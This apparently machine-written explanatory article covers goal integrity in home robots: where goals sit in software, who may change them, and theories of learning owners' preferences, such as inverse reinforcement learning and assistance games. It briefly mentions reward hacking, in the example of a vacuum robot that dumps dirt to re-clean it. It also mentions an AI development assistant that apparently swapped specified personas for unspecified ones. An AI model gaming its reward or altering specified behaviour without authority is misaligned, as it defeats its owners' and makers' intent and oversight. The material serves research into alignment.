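# Keeping a home robot's goals as intended after sale, personalisation and updates

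## What a home robot's goals are made of, and who can change them

A home robot is a machine with a body, sensors and software that does household work, such as tidying or fetching, without a person steering each movement. The maker issues its software. The owner buys or rents the robot and may personalise it, which means adapting it to the household. Partners, children, lodgers and visitors also give it orders or try to give it orders.

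A home robot has goal integrity if its behaviour keeps to the maker's safety limits and the owner's intent, and changes only through authorised channels. A safety limit is a constraint that no owner preference may override. For example, the maker of a robot that clears the kitchen might require it to keep blades and medicines out of a child's reach. If the owner likes things kept on a low open shelf where she can see them, the robot puts the mugs there but not the paring knife.

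Each part of the definition can fail alone. If the robot puts the knife on the shelf, it has broken the limit, even though it did what the owner's words literally ask. If it locks the mugs, plates and knife in a high cupboard, no child gets hurt, but it has ignored the owner's request. The third part is easier to overlook. If a dinner guest remarks that the mugs would be better off in the garage, and the robot then carries them there every night, nobody is in danger, but a person with no standing has changed the robot's job. Another guest's remark might change where it puts the medicines, which could be dangerous.

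*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, defines a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it. In the kitchen, using the low shelf is part of the goal and the child's reach is a constraint. The distinction matters when the two conflict, because the robot can set aside a preference but not a safety limit. The owner's instruction also doesn't express everything she intends, since she presumably wasn't thinking of insulin when she said "things".

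### A wrong goal and a clumsy robot

A robot might leave a knife on the low shelf because it is clumsy or because it has a wrong goal. A clumsy robot could drop the knife there while carrying it to the knife block. If the robot instead sets the knife down neatly, handle outwards, because it treats the shelf as the place where things go, the fault is in its goal.

Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of ability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills under unfamiliar conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the system have the capabilities needed for the intended goal and that its behaviour fit a goal other than the intended one. If the system lacks those capabilities, the fault is a capability failure.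 In the kitchen, this suggests asking the robot to put a knife in the block as a simple check. If it does this when asked but still shelves the knife every evening, clumsiness is probably not the explanation.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that getting better at predicting the effects of its actions tends to make a system less incompetent, but if its objective is biased, it also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a robot with a better gripper drops fewer knives, but if it wrongly aims to put them on the shelf, it also does that more reliably.

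A robot with the right goal and decent motor skills can still do the wrong thing because of a false belief. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that serves food to a user with a stored vegetarian preference. In one run, an operator made the arm lose a carrot. A recovery routine picked it up again and returned control to the robot's usual policy, which put the carrot in the bowl. In another, the experimenters put meat under a lid where the robot's notes recorded a carrot. The robot looked, corrected the note and did not serve the meat. If it had relied on the note, it would have served meat to a vegetarian, and an observer who saw only the plate could not have told whether the cause was a false belief or a wrong goal.

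### Five parts, and none of them is the goal

In a chess program one can point to the line of code that defines winning. A present-day robot has no such line for "clear the kitchen". Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, describe a deployed humanoid at update step $\tau$ as a bundle of five things:

$$s_\tau = (\pi_\tau, \Phi_\tau, \mathcal{M}_\tau, \mathcal{W}_\tau, \mathcal{B}_\tau)$$

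In this notation, $\pi$ is the policy, which maps the robot's sensor input and instructions to its actions. $\Phi$ is perception, and $\mathcal{M}$ is memory, which here includes the library of skills. $\mathcal{W}$ is the workflow that splits a job into steps, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the software's model of the body, including its calibration and wear.

The robot acts using this bundle in a fast loop, and a slow loop updates the bundle. The fast loop takes milliseconds to seconds, and all five parts stay fixed during it. The slow loop takes hours to months. It feeds the robot's experience $e_\tau$ into an update rule that produces the next version of the bundle, $s_{\tau+1} = \mathcal{E}(s_\tau, e_\tau, \theta_\tau)$, where $\theta$ stands for the settings of the update process. Nguyen and colleagues note that most humanoids still have no active slow loop, since their policies are trained once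 and then frozen.

None of the five parts in the bundle represents the goal. When a method learns a user's preferences, Nguyen and colleagues classify the change under $\theta$, which is outside those parts. Yet every part affects which goal the robot in effect pursues. If a perception update stops classifying a vegetable peeler as a blade, the safety limit covers fewer objects, even though nobody changed it. If a repair leaves the arm's height estimate wrong by ten centimetres, what the robot treats as "out of reach" changes too. The parts also depend on one another, so adding a skill to memory may require a change to the policy.

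The slow loop can still be quick. In CarryOn, the planner saves lasting preferences to memory during the conversation, so something a person says at dinner can change what the robot does with the dishes an hour later.

### The places where a goal can sit

Start with the policy's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), one network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe how developers usually make one. They first train a network on images and text from the internet. Then they fine-tune it, which means training the existing model further on a smaller set of data, here recordings of robots doing tasks, often under a person's remote control. This second stage mostly minimises

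$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the weights, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is what the robot has observed so far and $l$ is the instruction. The quantity falls as the network gives higher probability to what the demonstrator did. Nothing in it mentions shelves, blades or children. If the demonstrators always put knives in a high block, the weights carry a tendency to do likewise, with no record of whether the reason was safety or habit.

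Such tendencies can be weak. Wang and colleagues tested, in simulation, a VLA that other researchers had fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations. It still broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of 900 episodes, against 71.1% for the original model. (These were mostly matters of unwanted contact, so the figure mixes clumsiness with anything one would want to call a wrong goal.)

The robot's maker may not own the weights. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Agentic Robots* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled simulated robots on 42 tasks without task-specific fine-tuning. Its average success rate of 22.48% was low, but higher than the 19.34% achieved by the best purpose-trained policy in the comparison. If a maker builds on such a model, the model's supplier can also change the robot.

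The reward function is a rule that scores each outcome, with higher scores for better outcomes. Training adjusts the policy to raise that score, so the function shapes the robot but may not be stored on it. Some developers now let language models write the reward function. Eureka, a system that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, generates reward functions as program code, tries them out in simulated training and revises them. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks. A person can read the code and compare versions line by line, but a readable reward can still be wrong, and in this case no human specified the objective.

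Some robots do carry a close relative, the success model. CarryOn has a "visual judge", a vision-language model that uses camera images to classify a step as still running, succeeded or failed. For each step, the planner writes one text for the arm and another for the judge, and the judge uses its own text if the two conflict. The arm could therefore receive "put the knife away" while the judge checks for "knife on shelf".

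A maker can state limits in plain words in the planner's written rules. In CarryOn, these run to several pages. They forbid the planner, itself a language model, to move objects unless someone asks for it in that turn, to substitute another object for the one named, or to apply one user's facts to another. A separate program enforces a few of the rules, such as the duty to correct a stale note about where things are, but most depend on the language model following them. With two users' profiles loaded, 16 of the 18 steps the planner issued on the real robot were correct. That is good for a prototype, but it would be rather weak protection for a medicine cupboard.

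The owner's shelf preference would most likely end up in persistent memory, the notes that a robot rereads in later sessions. CarryOn's note-taking rule keeps lasting preferences and standing prohibitions and drops one-off wishes such as "no salt this time", so "from now on, keep things on the low shelf" goes into the owner's profile. The stored line includes nothing about knives. When the planner reads it alongside its rules the next evening, where the paring knife goes depends on whether one of those rules covers blades and whether the planner gives that rule priority.

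*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a design that keeps preferences and standing instructions in ordinary text files so that people can read and edit them. The files inform the robot's plans but don't command its motors directly. Other designs let the robot write more of its own rules. In *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026), a language model condenses interaction logs into "durable decision rules future planning must obey", with headings for hard preferences, forbidden items and order of priority. These rules depend on how the robot's software interprets what people did and said.

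Skills and adapters are the parts that someone can add. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the main weights stay fixed. A skill may be an adapter, a separate small policy or ordinary control code. Swapping skills can change what a robot does even if its planner stays the same. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), the set-up kept the planner from drifting, but the resulting actions changed more than under any of the three rival methods. They scored 0.65 on the paper's drift measure, against 0.31 for one of the rivals. In a home, a tidying skill that defines "put away" as "nearest free surface" could put knives on a low shelf even though the plan had not changed.

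Robots can also revise their skills. After failed attempts to grasp a bottle of barbecue sauce in simulation, CarryOn's reflection step raised the grasp height from 66 to 110 millimetres, then lowered it to 105. An automatic check rejected malformed or out-of-range values. Such changes affect how clumsy a robot is far more than they affect its goals, which is a good reason to let the robot make them.

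Finally, owner settings are values that the policy or planner takes as input. GentleHumanoid, another system in Nguyen and colleagues' survey, accepts a force limit between 5 newtons, gentle enough to hold a balloon, and 15 newtons, strong enough to help someone stand up. Changing the limit requires no retraining. Nguyen and colleagues argue that preferences held this way are easy to apply, inspect and reverse, but they also worry that a wrong preference in a physical robot can injure someone.

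### Who can write where

The entries below draw on the research designs just described and on inferences from how each place works. A maker could close any of these routes in a product.

| Place | Who can write to it | How often | How easily a change is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Maker; supplier of the underlying model; the robot itself, if it learns on the job | Hours to months | Reinstalling an old version is easy; removing one habit is hard |
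| Reward and success models | Maker; the robot itself, in designs that generate rewards | Each training round | Easy for the code; a policy already trained on it keeps the effect |
| Planner's written rules | Maker, including its development tools | Each software release | Easy: restore the old text |
| Persistent memory | The robot itself, from what the owner, household members or visitors say; the owner directly, if the files are open | During a conversation, or nightly | Easy for an entry someone knows about; hard once a summary has replaced the history |
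| Skills and adapters | Maker; skill developers; the robot itself, after failures | Each installation or revision | Fairly easy, if the old version still fits |
| Owner settings | Owner; any household member with access | Any time | Easy, once someone notices |

Changes to a home robot are not always easy to make or undo. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested returning to the previous version after an upgrade ran into trouble such as sensor noise or slow motors, and this succeeded in 79.6% of attempts. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) compares robots that hold only written summaries of the home, such as those a language model revises every night, with robots that can also consult the raw history of sightings. Access to that history helped when an old routine came back. It would presumably also help in undoing a mistaken preference, since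 a nightly rewrite that keeps no history leaves no earlier record to restore. New weights may not take effect immediately because, as Gao and colleagues point out, releasing them does not by itself activate them on any robot. Two identical machines in neighbouring flats may therefore run different versions.

Memory is also where authorisation looks weakest. CarryOn treats the last speaker to say who they are as the active user, and acts for a default user if nobody has been identified. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a home a ten-year-old could set a standing instruction by saying "I'm Mum". *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between people and robots, requires a robot to treat a delivery person differently from a resident, but the robot can do this only if it can tell them apart.

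Relatives may also change a family robot's settings without the main user knowing, though rigid access controls may be impractical at home, according to *Who Should I Believe?* (2025). The study examined what people do when a family healthcare robot contradicts their own memory. Of 35 participants who blamed the discrepancy on a third party, such as a partner or child, 12 would still have followed the robot's suggestion. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), participants who worried about children using home robots requested parental controls more often than any other feature. They mainly wanted to control what data the robot collects, which is different from controlling who can teach it things such as where the knives go.

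A maker can also change a robot's goals by accident. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving software personas rather than robots, in which a team moved its system to a new development environment. Three of the six specified personas disappeared and three that nobody had specified took their place, apparently because of an AI assistant in the new tools. This happened before any user had spoken to the system. A maker's rule about blades could be lost from a planner's instructions in the same way, and a test that compares the robot's behaviour only with the installed rules would not detect the loss.

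Some changes don't come through any channel. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists the events after which an earlier claim that a robot is safe may lapse, including fine-tuning, software updates, new users and new policies about who holds authority. When a toddler moves in, or learns to drag a chair to the counter, the shelves that count as out of reach change, even though every file on the robot stays the same.

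## Theory of how a robot learns what its owner wants

An owner can tell a robot to keep the glasses within easy reach, but she can't list every object, visitor and accident that should change what it does. The maker has the same problem across thousands of kitchens. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical paper on badly chosen goals, assumes that a designer's true reward function is too complex to write out exactly, so the machine optimises a proxy, a simpler stand-in. Optimising a proxy can lead to behaviour the designer didn't want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and its best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again.

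Getting the intended goals into a machine is called value loading, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) cites Bostrom on the harm that mistakes in hand-coded values could do, and says this is why researchers have proposed machines that learn values as they develop, roughly as children do.

An early proposal of this kind came from Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*. According to *Value learning*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Dewey objected to ordinary reinforcement learning because a machine that maximises a specific reward can drift away from what people value. His alternative holds a whole pool of utility functions (rules that score outcomes, much like reward functions) with a probability on each. To choose an action $a$, it goes through every possible future history $h$ and computes

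$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, points out that when the machine evaluates a possible future, it weights the utility functions as it would if that future came about. Its choice therefore already takes into account what it expects to learn. The formula does not specify how an owner's behaviour should change $P(U \mid h)$, and most later theory is about that term.

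### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Early versions assumed that the person acts perfectly, which is hopeless in a kitchen, where one misplaced glass would rule out the truth. The usual repair is a noisy-choice model, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R_\theta(c')}}$$

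Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $c'$ runs over all the options she had, and $\theta$ is a hypothesis about what she wants. $R_\theta(c)$ is the reward of $c$ under that hypothesis. $\beta$ sets how closely her choices follow what she wants. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest reward.

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about its owner. Either she wants glasses within easy reach, on the low shelf, or she wants them out of a child's reach, on the high one. The robot initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Under either hypothesis the preferred shelf is worth 1 and the other 0, and $\beta$ is 2. If she wants easy reach, the chance that she puts a glass on the low shelf is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. If she wants it out of a child's reach, the chance is 0.12. After she puts one glass on the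 low shelf, the probability of the easy-reach hypothesis rises to 0.88. A second glass there multiplies the odds by $e^2$ again, about 7.4, and raises the probability to 0.98.

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same two glasses would give only 0.73. Much therefore depends on $\beta$, which somebody has to set or estimate. Its value has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ yields exactly the same predictions.

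Suppose that on both evenings the owner was also carrying a stack of plates and couldn't reach up. She wants the glasses away from the child and meant to move them later. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but it assigns a probability of 0.98 to the wrong hypothesis because it didn't consider that her hands might be full. If it had allowed an even chance each evening that she could reach only the low shelf, the probability after two glasses would have been 0.74, which is low enough to make asking her worthwhile.

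*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error, where the robot is wrong about which options the person had. Some of the kinds it classifies neither help nor harm on average, so a maker needn't fix every one. The full-hands error is harmful here because it always biases the robot towards the same shelf.

Including the danger in the rewards makes this case worse. Suppose that under the child-safety hypothesis a glass on the low shelf is worth −5 instead of 0. The model then predicts that an owner who cared about child safety would put one there about six times in a million. A single careless placement raises the probability of the easy-reach hypothesis above 0.9999. In this model, a single slip becomes stronger evidence that the owner doesn't mind the harm as the harm gets more serious. That seems a good reason to set the maker's safety limits independently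 of anything the robot infers from behaviour.

Even if people never made mistakes, their behaviour would leave some ambiguity about what they want. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) notes that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, and that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. For one common family of methods, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that observation can't determine the rewards for things the person never does, or remove the ambiguity from what theorists call potential shaping. For example, adding a point for picking up a glass and subtracting one for setting it down cancels out over the evening and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

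*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an observer can identify the reward exactly if they already know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. In the kitchen, the maker might assume that leaving everything in place has zero reward for the owner. The maker has to supply this assumption because the owner's behaviour can't confirm it.

### Teaching as a game

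In the standard set-up, the robot watches someone who behaves as though it weren't there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors see two flaws in this. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want her to have coffee. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the robot learns little from watching someone act efficiently. Someone who makes coffee quickly never shows where she keeps the spare beans or what to do when the pot has sat on the hot plate too long.

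"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, a reward parameter $\theta$ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. At each step both players act, both see what the other did, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two actions. Because the reward is shared, the robot gains by finding out what $\theta$ is and the human gains by showing it, so designers don't have to program teaching or asking as separate aims.

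In their small example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching the robot this way gives a higher total whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who considered only her own turn would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

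The paper's experiment was a simulation on a grid, with software playing both the teacher and the robot. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach beat those that only did the task efficiently on every measure. The teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy teacher. A robot that expects a perfect teacher can't tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best path.

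For a household, this suggests that an owner who wants glasses kept high should move a few there slowly, with her hands free, while the robot watches. But the robot has to know when she is teaching. If it reads every placement as a lesson, a glass she put down while carrying plates could mislead it even more. The best pair of strategies in the game requires the players to agree on them beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with real people.

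Finding good strategies also takes a lot of computation, though less than it used to. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the complexity by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of these games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty about the goal in a single step. The robot considers why a person who wanted to be understood would pick this action over another that served the task equally well. The usual inference method can't learn from such a choice because it rates both actions equally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method on a block-building task that is much simpler than work in a kitchen.

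*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the principles behind such games, known as assistance games. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty also affects whether a robot lets someone switch it off, which the next section covers. Having only that objective is awkward for a home robot, because a maker's safety limit isn't one of the owner's preferences. In this framework, the limit would have to be a restriction on what the robot can do, whatever it learns about the owner.

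### A written reward as evidence

The maker's stated goals need interpreting too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function that a designer wrote down as evidence about the one she meant. A designer tests her reward in certain settings and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. It therefore reveals a lot about those settings and very little about others. In their notation, $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights she wrote, $w^*$ the set she intended and $\tilde{M}$ the setting she had in mind:

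$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\,]\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a course of action, $\phi(\xi)$ counts its relevant features, and $\pi$ describes how a robot with the written reward would behave. This is the same noisy-choice model as before, except that the designer is choosing a reward function instead of the owner choosing a shelf. Inverting the model gives a probability for each reward the designer might have meant.

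Suppose the maker's test kitchens contained mugs, plates and knives but no insulin pens. Whatever weight the written reward implies for insulin pens is accidental, because any other weight would have passed the same tests. A robot that follows the written reward literally uses that weight anyway. With inverse reward design, the robot instead considers a wide range of possible weights for insulin pens and a narrow range for mugs.

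The robot also needs a way to act on that spread. Maximising the average reward would ignore it, because that amounts to planning with a single average set of weights. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their co-authors sample many plausible sets of weights and pick the plan whose worst score is highest. The earlier paper on the cooperative game proves that maximising the average is best for a robot that can learn nothing more. These results are compatible, because the average is best if the robot's probabilities are right, while planning for the worst case is a precaution in case they are badly wrong.

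In simulated tests on grid maps, the designer had prepared for dirt and grass, but the robot then met lava. A cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw sensor values per square. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the known terrain types, because some lava then counted as a target. A home robot could run into the same problem if its vision system labels an insulin pen "pen" before the reward is calculated, because the label hides the fact that the object is new.

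Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot, which avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee, will avoid pots of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better. Their model also treats the designer's errors as independent, though a maker whose staff have no children may forget child safety everywhere at once. The robot also has to know how the designer arrived at the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats both the set of rewards she chose from and how the robot would behave under the one she picked as known in advance.

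*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this approach to make the designer's job easier. She writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines them, treating each as separate evidence about what she meant. A maker could write one reward for a kitchen with a toddler and another for a kitchen without one, instead of a single rule that covers both.

### Preferences or mistakes

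The noisy-choice model allows for mistakes but assumes that they scatter around what the person wants. Real mistakes often go in the same direction. For example, an owner may want glasses kept high but put them low every night out of twenty years' habit. The model can't distinguish this owner from one who wants them low.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a robot could infer if it assumed nothing about how well people plan. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The robot can observe at most the policy $\pi$. Even if it knows $\pi$ perfectly, and so can predict where its owner will put every glass, it can't recover the pair. An owner who puts glasses on low shelves may want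 them there and act sensibly, may want them on high shelves and reliably do whatever serves that aim worst, or may want nothing and put them on low shelves anyway. In general, if $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, because $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, and the two minus signs cancel.

Watching the owner in more situations can reduce some of the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help here because the robot already predicts everything she will do. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the maximum possible.

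An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Flipping both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. The empty explanations, such as the one in which she wants nothing, are among the shortest of all. A sensible account of a real person is long, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. (They argue for this last step and label it a conjecture. The proofs also need a "reasonable" programming language, since one could rig a language to make any favoured answer short.)

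They respond to their result by arguing that a robot needs "normative assumptions", or starting beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently have such beliefs, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. A maker could assume that an owner who mutters "wrong shelf" has made an error, or that parents don't want toddlers near broken glass. Speech is also behaviour, so an owner's remarks help only if the robot assumes they are mostly true.

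An appendix to the paper considers inferring what people want from how they reach a decision. A poker player may call a bet because she wants to win money, or because she wants to lose to an opponent she fancies and wrongly believes he has the better hand. Observing the steps of her reasoning would distinguish these motives even when the call alone would not. A home robot cannot observe its owner's reasoning in this way.

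The theorem shows that part of what a robot appears to learn about people's preferences comes from assumptions its maker put in. It doesn't show that robots can't learn preferences from people, though it is sometimes read that way. The noisy-choice model is one of these assumptions, and a fairly strong one. Anyone auditing a home robot could reasonably ask to see these assumptions written down.

### Reasons outside the robot's hypotheses

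The owner with her hands full is an example of a more general failure. Keeping a probability on every hypothesis protects a robot only if one of them is roughly true. Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate $\beta$ along with the person's goal. If no hypothesis explains her behaviour, they all fit best with a low $\beta$, as if she were acting at random. The robot can treat this as a sign that its list of explanations may be too short.

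In the kitchen example, suppose the robot considers two values of $\beta$, 0 and 2, equally likely at first. On two evenings the owner has her hands full and puts a glass on the low shelf. On the next two her hands are free and she uses the high one. A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 2 ends where it began, at 0.5 for each hypothesis, with no sign that anything is wrong. But a robot that also estimates $\beta$ ends with a probability of 0.85 that neither hypothesis explains her choices, so it can stop and ask her.

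The alarm goes off only because of the last two evenings. After the first two evenings, the probability that neither hypothesis explains her behaviour has dropped from 0.5 to 0.39, because two glasses on the low shelf fit the wrong explanation so well.

Bobu and colleagues found both outcomes in an experiment with a real robot arm. Twelve participants guided the arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered efficient movement, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a goal the robot could not represent, its confidence was low throughout, as intended. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also happened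 to avoid the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred from them, with high confidence, that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Adding the other participants' demonstrations reduced that confidence but did not entirely remove the error.

Another twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it during a task. The estimated $\beta$ was significantly higher when they were correcting something the robot could represent. Pushes meant to correct anything else would still have changed the robot's learned weights noticeably if it had taken them at face value.

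A low estimate doesn't determine what the robot should do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it ask for clarification when it shares a task with someone. A robot carrying out a task close to a person might instead ignore corrections it can't explain. Ignoring them is troubling in a home, because the owner may be trying to keep coffee away from a baby.

Giving the robot more hypotheses is of limited help, because a more expressive model makes it easier to fit some explanation to whatever a person does, and more input is then needed to expose a wrong one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their experiments used only a handful of features. It would presumably be more serious for a large neural network.

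A robot can also misread its owner's choices even when the right goal is among its hypotheses. People often choose something because of what it leads to. An owner may clear the worktop every evening only because she is about to cook. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward learner that assumes people value what they choose for its own sake. In the paper's constructed example, confusing means with ends even slightly leads the robot to the worst possible result. Because the example is constructed, we can't infer from it how common this would be with real owners.

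### What the proofs assume

Results like these depend on their assumptions. A theorem can show that a robot will never settle a question by watching alone, or that a particular rule is best if people behave in a particular way, but not how often a robot in a kitchen will choose the wrong shelf. For example, the theorem on efficient demonstrations proves only that they teach badly in some games.

Most of the models assume that the person has a consistent ranking of outcomes for the robot to learn. The cooperative game also keeps $\theta$ fixed throughout, so the owner never changes her mind. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a philosophical critique, disputes that there is always a true utility function to estimate. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, a robot that is unsure which utility function its owner has may be wrong to assume she has one. This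 objection is rather weak for glasses on a shelf, since most people could say which shelf they want. It is stronger when an adult daughter is deciding how closely a robot should watch her elderly father, because his safety and his privacy may not trade off at any fixed rate.

The critique also argues that these methods turn a description of what people do into a prescription for what a machine should do. The owner with the twenty-year habit is a fair example. The critique grants that assistance games have the advantage of representing the robot's uncertainty explicitly. But Brown and colleagues observe that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning offers no way to check whether the robot has ended up with the right values, so a separate test is needed.

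The theory also describes a more orderly machine than most of those in the previous section. For example, a sentence in one of CarryOn's user profiles, such as "wants things on the low shelf", has no probability attached, so the planner can't distinguish a preference the owner stated ten times from one the robot picked up on a busy evening. The theory gives makers a reason to store the supporting evidence next to each sentence.

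### More than one person in the kitchen

Suppose the owner wants the glasses low and her partner wants them high. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people and has the robot maximise the sum of their payoffs. With a fixed number of people, this is the same as maximising the average.

Adding two people's payoffs requires a common unit, which their choices don't provide. Doubling all of one person's rewards and halving their $\beta$, the measure of how consistently they choose the better option, leaves their predicted choices unchanged. But it can change whose preference prevails when the robot adds the payoffs. If the partner always puts glasses on the high shelf while the owner is a little haphazard, the partner may care more about where the glasses go, or he may only be tidier. A robot that assumes the same $\beta$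 for both treats his consistency as a stronger preference and gives him more say. More observation won't settle how one person's convenience compares with another's, so somebody has to make that judgement about fairness.

Averaging the settings themselves can be even worse. For example, a shelf halfway up might be too high for an owner in a wheelchair but still within reach of a child standing on a chair.

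People may also respond strategically. If the partner learns that the robot adds up strengths of preference, he can exaggerate his. Gibbard's theorem, a result in social choice theory, is roughly that with three or more possible outcomes, such as two shelves and a locked cupboard, a person can sometimes gain by misrepresenting what she wants under any deterministic procedure that isn't a dictatorship. Fickinger, Zhuang and their co-authors suggest a partial remedy. Someone who demonstrates a false preference has to live with the worse option while demonstrating it, which reduces the temptation to pretend.

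Eckersley is more sceptical of the whole approach. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, he draws on impossibility theorems from ethics to argue that a machine with several irreducible objectives shouldn't have a single utility function. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) offers a practical alternative to averaging. Each user marks options as preferred, disliked or neutral and gives reasons. If one person likes an option that another dislikes, the robot weighs the arguments for and against it. For example, "the child can reach that shelf" can count heavily against the low shelf, even if most of the household prefers it. People can then see why they were overruled. Someone still has to decide how much each reason weighs, and a safety limit is absolute only if the maker exempts it from this weighing.

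The robot first needs a list of the people whose preferences count. The mathematics assumes this list is given, but a real household may include children, lodgers and a grandmother who visits on Sundays. Summing the preferences of everyone present equally would give a dinner guest the same weight as a resident.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same main title, find that people have little reason to distort what they do if they obtain a large enough share of the benefit through their own work. The robot can then infer their preferences from their actions. For example, a couple who put most of the glasses away themselves would give the robot fairly honest evidence of their preferences. The robot gets less of this evidence as it takes over more of the tidying.

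## Theory of robots whose goals or owners change

In most of the models above, the owner's wishes stay fixed while the robot learns them. But over the years that a robot spends in a house, its owner may have a baby, break a hip or change her mind, and the maker will want to correct its own mistakes. Would a robot that pursues one goal accept a new one? If the owner's wishes have changed, perhaps partly because of the robot, should it serve the old ones or the new ones?

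### Why a goal gives a reason to keep it

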